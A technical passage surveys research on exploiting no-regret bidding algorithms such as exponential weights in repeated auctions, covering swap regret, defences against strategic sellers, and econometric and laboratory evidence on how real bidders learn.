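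The seller first makes the first option free for δT rounds. For a buyer with value v, that option then has a lead of vδT, leaving aside how often that value comes up. The seller then charges 1 for the first option and makes the second free. Each round, the first option now loses the buyer 1 − v, while the second would earn v. The gap therefore shrinks by v + (1 − v) = 1 a round whatever v is, and the buyer switches after vδT rounds. The buyer then gets the item free until the second option starts to charge, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle the buyer pays 1 in roughly a fraction v of the rounds and nothing in the others, so its average price is about v. The seller doesn't need to know v, and the same schedule works for any distribution of values.

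With δ = 0.05, each cycle is 5% shorter than the one before, and 59 options guarantee the seller at least 90% of the buyer's average value, or 0.45T in the example. No seller can take more than the full value from a no-regret buyer, because the buyer could always have bid 0. But the result describes very long games. The last free stage lasts about T/400 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds it lasts about 25, and a buyer with a sensible learning rate would hardly react to it.

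### Buyers who never bid above their value

Both schemes encourage the buyer to bid 1 for items it values at less than 1. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value never helps, so a careful buyer might delete such bids from its list. Even then, the seller can earn more than T/4 by running a first-price auction and lowering the reserve price over time.

In the same example, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins at a price of 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 loses for the first T/3 rounds and then wins at a price of 1/4.

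- With a value of 1/4, the buyer gets the item in the last 2T/3 rounds and pays T/12 in total.
- With a value of 1/2, it bids 1/2 until the reserve falls and 1/4 afterwards, and also pays T/12. (The first price leaves it no profit, so the seller has to charge slightly less than the bid to make sure it buys.)
- With a value of 1, it bids 1/2 throughout and pays T/8. A bid of 1/4 would earn 3/4 a round after the reserve falls, against 1/2 for the higher bid, but it starts T/3 rounds late and catches up only in round T.

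These payments total 7T/24, or about 0.29T. The buyer gets the item in every round when its value is 1/2 or 1, but pays an average of 1/3 at the lower of these values and 1/2 at the higher. If an auction set these prices according to the value each buyer reported, a buyer with a value of 1 would report 1/2.

Braverman and colleagues find the best such scheme with a linear program. Let q_i be the probability of value v_i, x_i the share of rounds in which a buyer with that value gets the item, and u_i its average profit. The seller maximises

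Σ q_i · (v_i · x_i − u_i), subject to u_i ≥ (v_i − v_j) · x_j for every lower value v_j,

with each x_i between 0 and 1 and no u_i below zero. A truthful auction would need u_j added to the right-hand side of the constraint, because a bidder who imitates a lower value also gets that value's profit. A seller facing a mean-based learner, one that almost never makes a bid whose total lags well behind the best, doesn't have to leave the buyer that extra amount. In the example, the program's maximum is exactly 7/24. The ceiling applies to every no-regret buyer who never overbids, mean-based or not, provided that a higher bid never has a lower chance of winning.

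The gain can be much larger than in this example. For some distributions of values between 1 and H, the best fixed price earns about 1 per round, the falling reserve earns on the order of ln ln H, and the average value is on the order of ln H.

### Several buyers

With more than one buyer, a seller who wants the full value must also find out who values the item most in each round. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) show how to do this for any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

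Their auction divides the game into phases and provides a separate option for each possible value. In the first half of a phase, the seller runs a second-price auction in which each option stands for a bid of the corresponding value. Honest bidding is best, so the honest option builds up a lead. In the second half, the seller runs the same auction but adds surcharges that use up the lead. The seller then moves every value to a new option for the next phase. Throughout, the item almost always goes to the buyer with the highest value, while the buyers' profits keep returning to about zero.

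For two buyers with the values from the example, the highest value averages 21/32, so the seller's revenue approaches 0.66T. The best truthful auction earns 7T/16, or 0.44T. Cai and colleagues call their auction impractical and don't intend it as a guide for real sellers. The theory is harder if the buyers never overbid, because a falling reserve price is no longer always the best scheme and natural extensions of the linear program allow outcomes that no auction can produce.

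### Commitment and swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask the same question about two-player games in general. Their benchmark is the opponent's commitment payoff, or Stackelberg value, which is the most the opponent can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner best-reply to it. For the seller above, it is the revenue from the best fixed price.

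An opponent can get arbitrarily close to this payoff against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The opponent plays the commitment strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner makes such replies tends to zero. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows by counterexample that the guarantee can fail with two or more learners. It proves a weaker guarantee by assuming that the learners answer the commitment with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

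The opponent can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner. In this game, the opponent picks the row and the learner picks the column, and each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The commitment payoff is 0. The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, its average payoff when the learner plays Right is at most 0.

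If the opponent plays Top for the first T/2 rounds and Bottom for the rest, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right after the first half are 0.005T, −0.5T and 0. Left falls behind Right after another 0.005T rounds. Middle gains 1 a round throughout the second half, but it starts so far behind that it catches up with Right only in the last round. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half, and the opponent averages about 0.99 a round over the game.

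The learner ends with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 1 more each time. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake:

max over f of Σ u(f(b_t), m_t) − Σ u(b_t, m_t),

where b_t is the learner's action, m_t is the opponent's, and f names a replacement for each of the learner's actions. Ordinary regret considers only replacements that turn every action into the same one. In this game the learner's swap regret is about 0.495T.

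Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that an opponent facing a learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than T can beat its commitment payoff by at most a vanishing amount per round. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play, since otherwise the learner would have earned noticeably more by switching to another action in those rounds, which low swap regret rules out. The opponent's average payoff in the group is then at most about what it could have earned by committing to that average play, which is no more than the commitment payoff, and the same bound holds for the whole game.

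Any no-regret learner is safe in two kinds of game. In constant-sum games, the opponent's gain is the learner's loss, and the minimax theorem limits both. In games where the learner has only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. Swap regret adds only one comparison, which is exchanging the two actions, and the gain from that exchange is the sum of the two ordinary regrets.

Yet the seller exploited the buyer in the first example, even though the buyer had only two bids. Each copy of the rule had no swap regret on its own, but the seller profited from differences between the copies. The buyer kept paying 1 when its value was 1/2 after it had learned to stop when its value was 1/4. When values change, protection therefore requires more than low swap regret over bids.

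Low swap regret is also necessary for general protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to turn any payoff sequence on which a learner has large swap regret into a game. In each round, the opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would have gained from the best replacement of its actions. A learner that best-replies to a commitment can't gain from any replacement, so the opponent can't earn a positive payoff by committing, but against the actual learner the opponent earns half the swap regret in total.

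Finding the best way to exploit a learner is harder than finding a way that works. Deng, Schneider and Sivan treat the gaps between the total payoffs of the learner's actions as a state that the opponent can influence, since these gaps almost completely determine what a mean-based learner does next. They leave open how to compute the opponent's best strategy.

### Why exponential weights is Pareto-dominated

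A learner might accept being exploitable in some games if exponential weights did better in others. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms across all possible opponents. The learner knows its own payoffs but not the opponent's, and commits to an algorithm. The opponent knows the algorithm and plays the sequence that is best for itself over the whole game. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if its long-run average payoff is at least as high against every opponent and higher against some.

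Researchers have found large classes of games in which some other algorithm dominates exponential weights. The same is true of every rule that follows the totals with a fixed, strongly convex regulariser, such as the quadratic penalty.

The proof replaces each algorithm with a menu. Over a long game, the players' average payoffs depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs. An algorithm's menu is the set of all such frequencies that an opponent can bring about, and the opponent picks the item it likes best. Three facts about these menus lead to the result:

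1. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret algorithm contains it.
2. The worst item for the learner is equally bad in every no-regret menu. It gives the learner the amount it could guarantee against an opponent who only wanted to hurt it.
3. If a menu contains the no-swap-regret menu, adding or removing other items leaves a menu that some algorithm can produce, as long as the set stays closed and convex.

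Suppose that the menu of exponential weights has a corner that gives the learner this worst payoff and isn't in the no-swap-regret menu. If that corner is removed, an opponent who would have picked it has to pick something else, which is never worse for the learner and against some opponents is better. Opponents who preferred another corner still get it, so the algorithm with the smaller menu dominates exponential weights. The exploitation in the three-action game has the features of such a corner, because the learner averages 0, the lowest payoff that any opponent can force on a no-regret learner there, and has large swap regret.

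Removing a corner works only if the menu has finitely many corners, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have proved only for certain games that the menu of exponential weights meets this condition. They also prove that every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm dominates it. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, and the one that dominates exponential weights is often among them. In some contract games, both sides do better when the learner uses an exploitable rule.

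### Changing the learning rate

Adjusting η doesn't remove the weakness. Exponential weights is mean-based whenever ηT grows without limit, and Cai and colleagues note that this holds even if the rate changes over time. The regret guarantee requires the same condition, because the regret from learning slowly, about (ln N)/η, is small compared with T only if ηT is large. A rate low enough to stop the rule from being mean-based would therefore also give the learner regret proportional to T.

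The table shows the first example, in which the item is free for 5,000 rounds and then priced at 1 for another 5,000. The figures ignore chance variation in how often each value comes up.

| Learning rate | Seller's revenue | Buyer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 2,760 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 3,200 | 1,110 |
| 0.1 | 3,320 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 3,330 | 1,250 |

A buyer that learns very slowly reduces the seller's revenue but loses even more itself, because it turns down free items in the first half and buys overpriced items when its value is 1/4 in the second. At every learning rate in the table, the seller earns more than the 2,500 it would get from a fixed price.

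Some rules, such as greedy gradient descent, are not mean-based. Greedy gradient descent stores only its latest probabilities, not running totals. Zhao (2026) shows in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* that it can still have high swap regret, so opponents can exploit it in some games. Zhao leaves open whether a seller in a first-price auction could change the reserve price to exploit a bidder who runs a separate copy of the rule for each value.

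### Learning from one's own behaviour at other values

Braverman and colleagues' own defence addresses the differences between copies. It gives each copy an extra option for each lower value, which is to let the copy for that value pick the bid. Every copy then has low regret compared with each fixed bid and with imitating any copy for a lower value.

In the first example, the copy for 1/2 earned nothing. It would have earned T/24 by imitating the copy for 1/4, which stopped bidding 1 at round 2T/3. The improved rule would detect this missed gain.

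The defence works because having no regret about imitating another value is almost the same as having no incentive to report another value. The buyer's average purchases and payments therefore nearly satisfy the conditions for a truthful auction, and no truthful auction earns more from a single buyer than the best fixed price. If there are m possible values and the base algorithm has regret of order √T, the seller can exceed the revenue from the best fixed price by at most order m · T^(3/4).

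The method works under bandit feedback and extends to several bidders. If all of them use it, the seller can't do noticeably better than running the best single-round auction every time. But with several bidders, a copy must also be able to imitate higher values, so the references between copies can be circular. The bidder then has to solve a system of equations each round to find its bid probabilities, which takes on the order of (N + m)³ steps. With 101 bids and ten values, that is more than a million steps.

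### Algorithms with no swap regret

For games where the learner's payoffs don't depend on a private value, Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. It runs one copy of the algorithm, here exponential weights, for each action.

1. Each copy recommends a probability distribution over all the actions.
2. The learner finds a distribution p with a special property: picking a copy according to p and then an action according to that copy's recommendation gives each action a total probability of p(a).
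3. The learner draws its action from p.
4. The copy for action a receives the round's payoffs multiplied by p(a).

The copy for action a in effect handles the rounds in which the learner plays a. Because that copy has low regret, no replacement for a would have earned much more in those rounds. In the three-action game, a learner that moved from Left to Right would start a fresh record for Right, and Middle would look better on that record almost immediately, not just in the last round.

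The extra copies raise the regret bound. According to Hartline, a refined version of the construction keeps swap regret below 2√(TN ln N). For 101 actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 4,300, ten times the bound his analysis gives for ordinary regret.

Protection can also be slow to take effect. In another of Hartline's games, the opponent earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns ε if Up meets Right, and 0 otherwise. The opponent's commitment payoff is 0, since the learner answers any use of Up with Right. But the learner loses only ε by playing Left against Up, so a swap regret of r a round allows the opponent to earn up to r/ε a round. If ε is 0.01, the opponent could still earn 0.1 a round when the learner's swap regret is just 0.001 a round.

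### Exponential weights over value quantiles

Zhao's defence keeps exponential weights but applies it to something else. A bidder has no reason to bid less when its value is higher, so it can divide the range of values into consecutive intervals and assign a higher bid to each. Zhao describes such a strategy by the share of values that fall into each interval. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the possible bids are 0, 0.5 and 1. Shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 then mean bidding 0 up to a value of 0.4, bidding 0.5 up to a value of 0.9, and bidding 1 above that. The shares add up to 1, so exponential weights can produce them in the same way as probabilities. In each round:

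1. Exponential weights assigns a share to each bid.
2. The bidder uses the distribution of its values to convert the shares into cutoffs.
3. The bidder sees its value and makes the bid for that interval, without a random draw.
4. After the auction, it works out each bid's chance of winning and its payment.
5. It gives each bid a score, which is the rate at which its expected payoff would change if that bid's share grew at the expense of the highest bid's.
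6. Exponential weights treats the scores as payoffs and updates the shares.

Suppose there are no rivals and the seller runs a first-price auction with a reserve of 0.5. Extending the share of the bid 0.5 replaces some bids of 1 with bids of 0.5, which saves 0.5 each time. Extending the share of the bid 0 moves both cutoffs up. This saves the same 0.5 at the upper cutoff, and at the lower cutoff it saves a payment of 0.5 but gives up an item worth 0.4, a net gain of 0.1. The scores of the bids 0, 0.5 and 1 are therefore 0.6, 0.5 and 0. At η = 1, their new shares are 0.44, 0.50 and 0.06, so the lower cutoff has moved from 0.4 to 0.44, closer to 0.5, the value at which buying becomes worthwhile.

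The protection comes from an equation that links these scores to revenue. For each round, Zhao constructs a truthful auction that gives the item to the same values but charges the winner the lowest value that would still have won. The equation for a single bidder is

actual revenue − revenue of the truthful auction = score of bid 0 − average score.

In the example, the seller's expected revenue is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. The truthful auction would sell at a price of 0.4 when the value is above 0.4, and would earn 0.24. The seller therefore earns 0.11 more than in the truthful auction, which equals the gap between the score of bid 0 (0.6) and the average score (0.49).

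Summed over the game, the right-hand side is the learner's regret against putting the whole share on bid 0. Exponential weights keeps this regret to order √(T ln K), where K is the number of possible bids. No truthful auction earns more than Myerson's optimal auction. If all n bidders use the method, total revenue is therefore at most T times the optimal revenue plus a term of order n√(T ln K). This holds even if the seller sees the bidders' current strategies before choosing the auction. Each bidder's own regret is also of order √(T ln K), which no algorithm can improve on by more than a constant factor.

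With uniform values and bids of 0 and 1, the free-then-expensive scheme would earn about 3,470 over 10,000 rounds from a buyer that runs a separate copy of exponential weights for each value, provided that the copies follow their totals closely. The best fixed price earns 2,500. Against Zhao's method at η = 0.02, the scheme earns only about 450. While the item is free, the cutoff falls towards zero. The score advantage of bidding 1 equals the value at the cutoff, so it shrinks too, and bidding 1 builds up only a small lead. After the price rises, that lead falls by nearly 1 a round, and within about 280 rounds the buyer bids 0 for half of its possible values.

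In 2024, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan showed that greedy gradient descent on such shares protects bidders in first-price auctions with changing reserve prices. Zhao shows that any no-regret algorithm can replace gradient descent, and that exponential weights improves the dependence on the number of bids, K, from √K or worse to √(ln K).

The guarantee requires each bidder to have full feedback and to know the distribution of its own values, which Zhao assumes are independent of the other bidders' values. It also requires that raising a bid never reduces the chance of winning and that a bid of 0 costs nothing. The revenue cap also assumes that all the bidders use the method, so a bidder who adopts it alone gets the regret guarantee but not the cap. The method protects only against sellers in single-item auctions. In other games, an opponent can still exploit exponential weights.

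## How well the rule describes real bidders

The claim that real bidders have low regret is much weaker than the claim that they follow exponential weights. Bidders who use gradient descent also have low regret, as do bidders who have settled into a Nash equilibrium and never change their bids. Most of the evidence from real auctions concerns the weaker claim, and evidence about the rule itself comes mainly from laboratory games and simulations.

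### Measuring regret without knowing the value

An advertiser's regret depends on what a click is worth to it, which isn't in the auction's records. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore estimate the value and the regret together. They use data from Bing's search advertising, which was sold by generalised second-price auction. Ads were ranked by bid times a score for the ad, and an advertiser paid, for each click, the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

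Suppose the advertiser had always made some other bid b′. Let ΔP be the resulting change in its average number of clicks per auction, and ΔC the change in its average cost. If a click is worth v, its regret per auction is at most ε exactly when

v · ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε for every b′.

Higher bids would have brought more clicks. If the bidder's regret ε is small, those extra clicks can't have been worth much more than they cost, which gives an upper bound on the bidder's value per click, v. Lower bids give a lower bound. Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of v and ε, and the remaining pairs form a convex set.

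Suppose an advertiser gets 0.10 clicks per auction and pays 5 cents for them. A higher bid would have brought 0.12 clicks for 7 cents, so if the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most $1. A lower bid would have brought 0.07 clicks for 1.4 cents, so if the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at least $1.20. No value satisfies both conditions. Allowing some regret raises the upper limit and reduces the lower one, and they meet at a click value of $1.12 with a regret of 0.24 cents per auction. At that value, the advertiser earned 6.2 cents per auction, 3.7% less than the best fixed bid would have earned.

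Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to nine accounts in one industry over one week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because software probably ran them. Each account contained many listings with separate bids. For each listing, they picked the value that minimised regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

In a typical account, almost 30% of listings had practically zero or negative regret. Regret on the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred value on average, and tended to bid a slightly smaller share on listings with more regret. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret on a listing as a sign that the advertiser was still learning.

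The method picks the value per click that gives the bidder the lowest regret, so these figures are lower bounds on the true regret. They also assume that a click's value stayed the same all week. If the value changed, or the bidder cared about something other than profit from clicks, the bidder could appear to be still learning. Near-zero regret is consistent with successful learning, but also with a bidder who found a good bid long ago and left it alone.

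### A test with known values

In a laboratory, the researcher can assign each bidder's value. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) uses an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, bid for five ad positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player. Half the groups played a generalised second-price auction, and the other half played an auction in which bidding one's value is always best.

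Regret fell over time, but how far depended on the player's value. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6% compared with their best fixed bid. Those with the lowest value lost more than 50%, though they had little to earn. These low-value players bid too high, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant repeatedly accepting the worst positions. Players changed their bids increasingly often as the game went on, even where the best bid was their value.

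The regret method estimated values about as well as methods that assume equilibrium. In the generalised second-price auction, its typical error was 25.5%, against 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, and only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant. In the other auction, its error was 23.4%, the same as from averaging each player's bids. But in the generalised second-price auction, it estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average. Because overbidding raises the method's estimate of a bidder's value, it hides the regret that the overbidding caused. The same could have happened with the Bing listings, where the true values are unknown.

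### Predicting the next bid

Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested how well several learning models, not including exponential weights, predict bids. They used Bing records of a few thousand advertisers bidding on 13 popular keywords over two weeks. The models adjust a single bid using the slope of the payoff curve, with a step size that serves as the learning rate. Noti and Syrgkanis first estimated each advertiser's value from its regret, then chose the step size that best predicted its past bids.

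In one test, the models learned from the first 90% of an advertiser's hours and predicted its bids in the rest. In the other, they learned from its night-time bids and predicted its daytime bids on 762 days when the daytime bids were clearly higher. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, excluding outliers. Errors are comparable only within a column because the two tests cover different numbers of hours.

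| Forecasting method | Last 10% of hours | Daytime bids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Follow the leader | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4 | 19.7 |
| Random forest on the last two bids | 10.4 | 20.3 |
| Linear model on the last two bids | 10.7 | 22.1 |
| Neural network on the last two bids | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Prophet (a general forecasting tool) | 11.4 | 19.1 |

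Past bids alone predict slightly better than gradient descent when conditions stay the same, but gradient descent does better than all the methods based on past bids when conditions change. Part of this advantage arises because the learning models had data on how clicks and costs were changing during the day, while the other methods had only bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network similar information, its error came close to that of gradient descent.

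The first column also overstates how much can be learned about learning from the step size. Gradient descent with a small step predicts that the next bid will be close to the last one, which is a good guess for most advertisers in most hours. When the fitted step was negative, meaning the advertiser had tended to move against the slope, Noti and Syrgkanis used its absolute value. The second column distinguishes learning from best reply, but barely distinguishes gradient descent from follow the leader.

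Noti and Syrgkanis also found that the profit formula was incomplete. When they assumed that advertisers want a certain level of visibility as well as profit, the median error in the first test fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. A competent bidder can look like a poor one if its regret is measured with the wrong objective.

### Experience-weighted attraction

Economists who study laboratory games have tested rules much closer to exponential weights. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combine several learning theories in one model. Each action has an "attraction", which past payoffs raise or lower, and a player chooses actions with higher attractions more often. In the version that James and Reagle (2008), in *Experience Weighted Attraction in the First Price Auction and Becker Degroot Marschak*, apply to bidding, the attraction A of a bid b after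 round t is

A_t(b) = [φ · n_{t−1} · A_{t−1}(b) + c_t(b) · u_t(b)] / n_t, with n_t = (1 − κ) · φ · n_{t−1} + 1,

and the probability of making that bid next is proportional to exp(λ · A_t(b)). Here u_t(b) is the bid's payoff, n_t measures experience, and c_t(b) is 1 for the bid the player made and δ for all others.

If δ, φ and κ all equal 1, then n_t is always 1 and the attraction is the bid's total payoff. The model is then exponential weights, and λ is the learning rate. The other parameters describe departures from it:

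- δ is the attention a player pays to what other bids would have earned. At 0, the player learns only from the bid it made.
- φ is memory. Below 1, old payoffs fade, as they do with an entropy bonus.
- κ decides whether attractions grow like totals or stay on the scale of averages. With φ at 1 and κ at 0 they are essentially averages, so a fixed λ acts like a learning rate of λ/t, which falls too fast for the player to have no regret.

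Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. They generally estimated δ at around 0.5, so the typical player gave forgone payoffs about half the weight that exponential weights would. Their estimates of φ were generally between 0.8 and 1. At φ = 0.9, a payoff loses half its influence relative to new ones within seven rounds. Estimates of κ ranged from 0 to 1. They generally rejected both the special cases that ignore forgone payoffs and those that count them in full, although the latter did better in some constant-sum games.

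The exponential formula for turning attractions into probabilities has better support. In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games* (1998), the same two researchers found that it never fitted the data worse than a formula based on powers of the attractions, and usually fitted better. They also found that players differed, so a single learning rate would be wrong even if everybody used the same rule.

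### Does the model explain overbidding?

People in first-price auction experiments usually bid more than would maximise their expected profit, and keep doing so for 30 to 50 rounds. James and Reagle asked whether learning could explain this. They simulated a bidder who could offer up to $2 for an item worth $1, against a rival whose bids were uniformly distributed between $0 and $1, so the best bid was $0.50.

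With exponential weights at λ = 1, the average bid over 999 simulations fell from about $0.82 in round 2 to $0.50 in round 10, and stayed there. This is good bidding, but people don't bid this way. The simulated player that best matched human bidding had δ near 0, so it ignored forgone payoffs, and φ near 1, so it had a long memory. Its average bid was still about $0.98 in round 50.

James and Reagle's model errs in the same direction as people, but mostly because it has hardly learned anything. Bids drawn at random between $0 and $2 average $1.00, with a standard deviation of $0.58. The simulated bids had a standard deviation of $0.57, so after 50 rounds the bidder was still choosing almost at random. About half its bids exceeded the item's value, whereas James and Reagle note that people in these auctions typically don't bid above their value.

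### Recovering the parameters from bids

Even if bidders followed such a rule, a researcher might not be able to work out its parameters. *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models* (James and Reagle, 2013) tests this with the same simulations, where the true parameters are known.

The first test kept all the random draws fixed and compared the bid probabilities after 50 auctions under 216 combinations of δ, φ and κ with those under exponential weights. In the first-price auction, many combinations did not differ significantly from exponential weights, including δ = 0, φ = 0.4 and κ = 0, which gives no weight to forgone payoffs and quickly discounts past experience. James and Reagle repeated the test with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a person names a price for a lottery ticket and a random draw determines whether they keep the ticket or receive the drawn price.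 In that test, no combination with κ = 1 differed significantly from exponential weights.

The second test kept the parameters fixed and changed the draws. In 99% of the first-price simulations, two bidders using exponential weights ended up with significantly different probabilities after facing different rival bids. James and Reagle conclude that estimation is "a daunting task" because bidders with different parameters can behave in much the same way, while those with the same parameters can behave very differently.

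The first result is a more serious problem for estimation than the second, because a researcher who knows the rival bids can allow for them. How far the first result extends depends on the length of the bidding record. Their tables use a significance threshold of about 0.096, which is what the test would use for about 200 observations. A laboratory subject who makes 50 bids provides less evidence than that, and an advertiser with thousands of bids may provide much more. Both tests held λ at 1, so they don't show how well a researcher could recover the learning rate.

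### Simulated advertisers

Another approach is to assume that bidders follow the rule and use it to study auctions too complicated to solve. In *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) simulate advertisers who use exponential weights or Exp3-IX. An advertiser's type fixes its values and click rates, and each type has a separate copy of the algorithm. The paper rescales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 by adding the highest possible bid and dividing by the sum of the highest value and the highest bid. If both maxima are $5, a learning rate of 1 on the rescaled payoffs is a rate of 0.1 per dollar.

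In simple symmetric auctions, the simulated bids come close to the theoretical equilibrium. The simulations also compare standard formats with "soft floors", under which a winner pays its own bid if that bid is below a certain level and a second price if it is above. Soft floors can raise revenue when advertisers have to make one bid for several kinds of search. With a single kind of search and bidders who differ systematically, soft floors earned less than a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve price.

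Chen and colleagues also use the rule to infer bidders' values. They search for the distribution of values that makes simulated bids resemble observed ones, check the search on artificial data where they know the true distribution, and apply it to aggregate bids from a large e-commerce website. This can't test whether advertisers use exponential weights, because the search adjusts the values until the rule fits. Another rule might fit the same bids with different values. In the simple auctions, where the rule learns to bid roughly as in equilibrium, a model that assumed equilibrium should infer much the same values.

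### Separating the value, the learning rate and the rule

If a bidder does use exponential weights, its bids can in principle reveal both its value and its learning rate. Compare two bids, and let W be the number of extra auctions the first would have won so far and C the extra amount it would have paid. The log of the ratio of their probabilities is

η · (v · W − C).

A researcher who knows the rival bids can compute W and C. The effect of C on the log ratio gives η, and the effect of W gives η · v, so dividing the second by the first gives v. This fails when W and C grow in proportion. In a second-price auction where the rival always bids 0.5, each extra win costs 0.5, so the bidder's behaviour depends only on η · (v − 0.5). A bidder with a value of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 then behaves exactly like one with a value of 0.6 and a rate of 0.5. To estimate v, the researcher therefore needs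 prices that vary, and also needs to know what would have happened under bids the advertiser didn't make. Hartline notes that with partial feedback, a regret-based analysis requires that the bidder explore enough and that the researcher have access to its exploration probabilities.

Many low-regret rules end up at the same bid in a steady market, so telling exponential weights apart from the others requires a change in the market. In the earlier auction where a bid of 0.2 stopped winning after 1,000 rounds, exponential weights took about 500 rounds to switch and greedy gradient descent took about 50. If the bid had stopped winning after only 100 rounds, both would have taken about 50. Bidding logs would therefore be evidence for exponential weights, or at least for a rule that keeps running totals of past payoffs, if advertisers took longer to abandon a failing bid when it had worked for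 longer.
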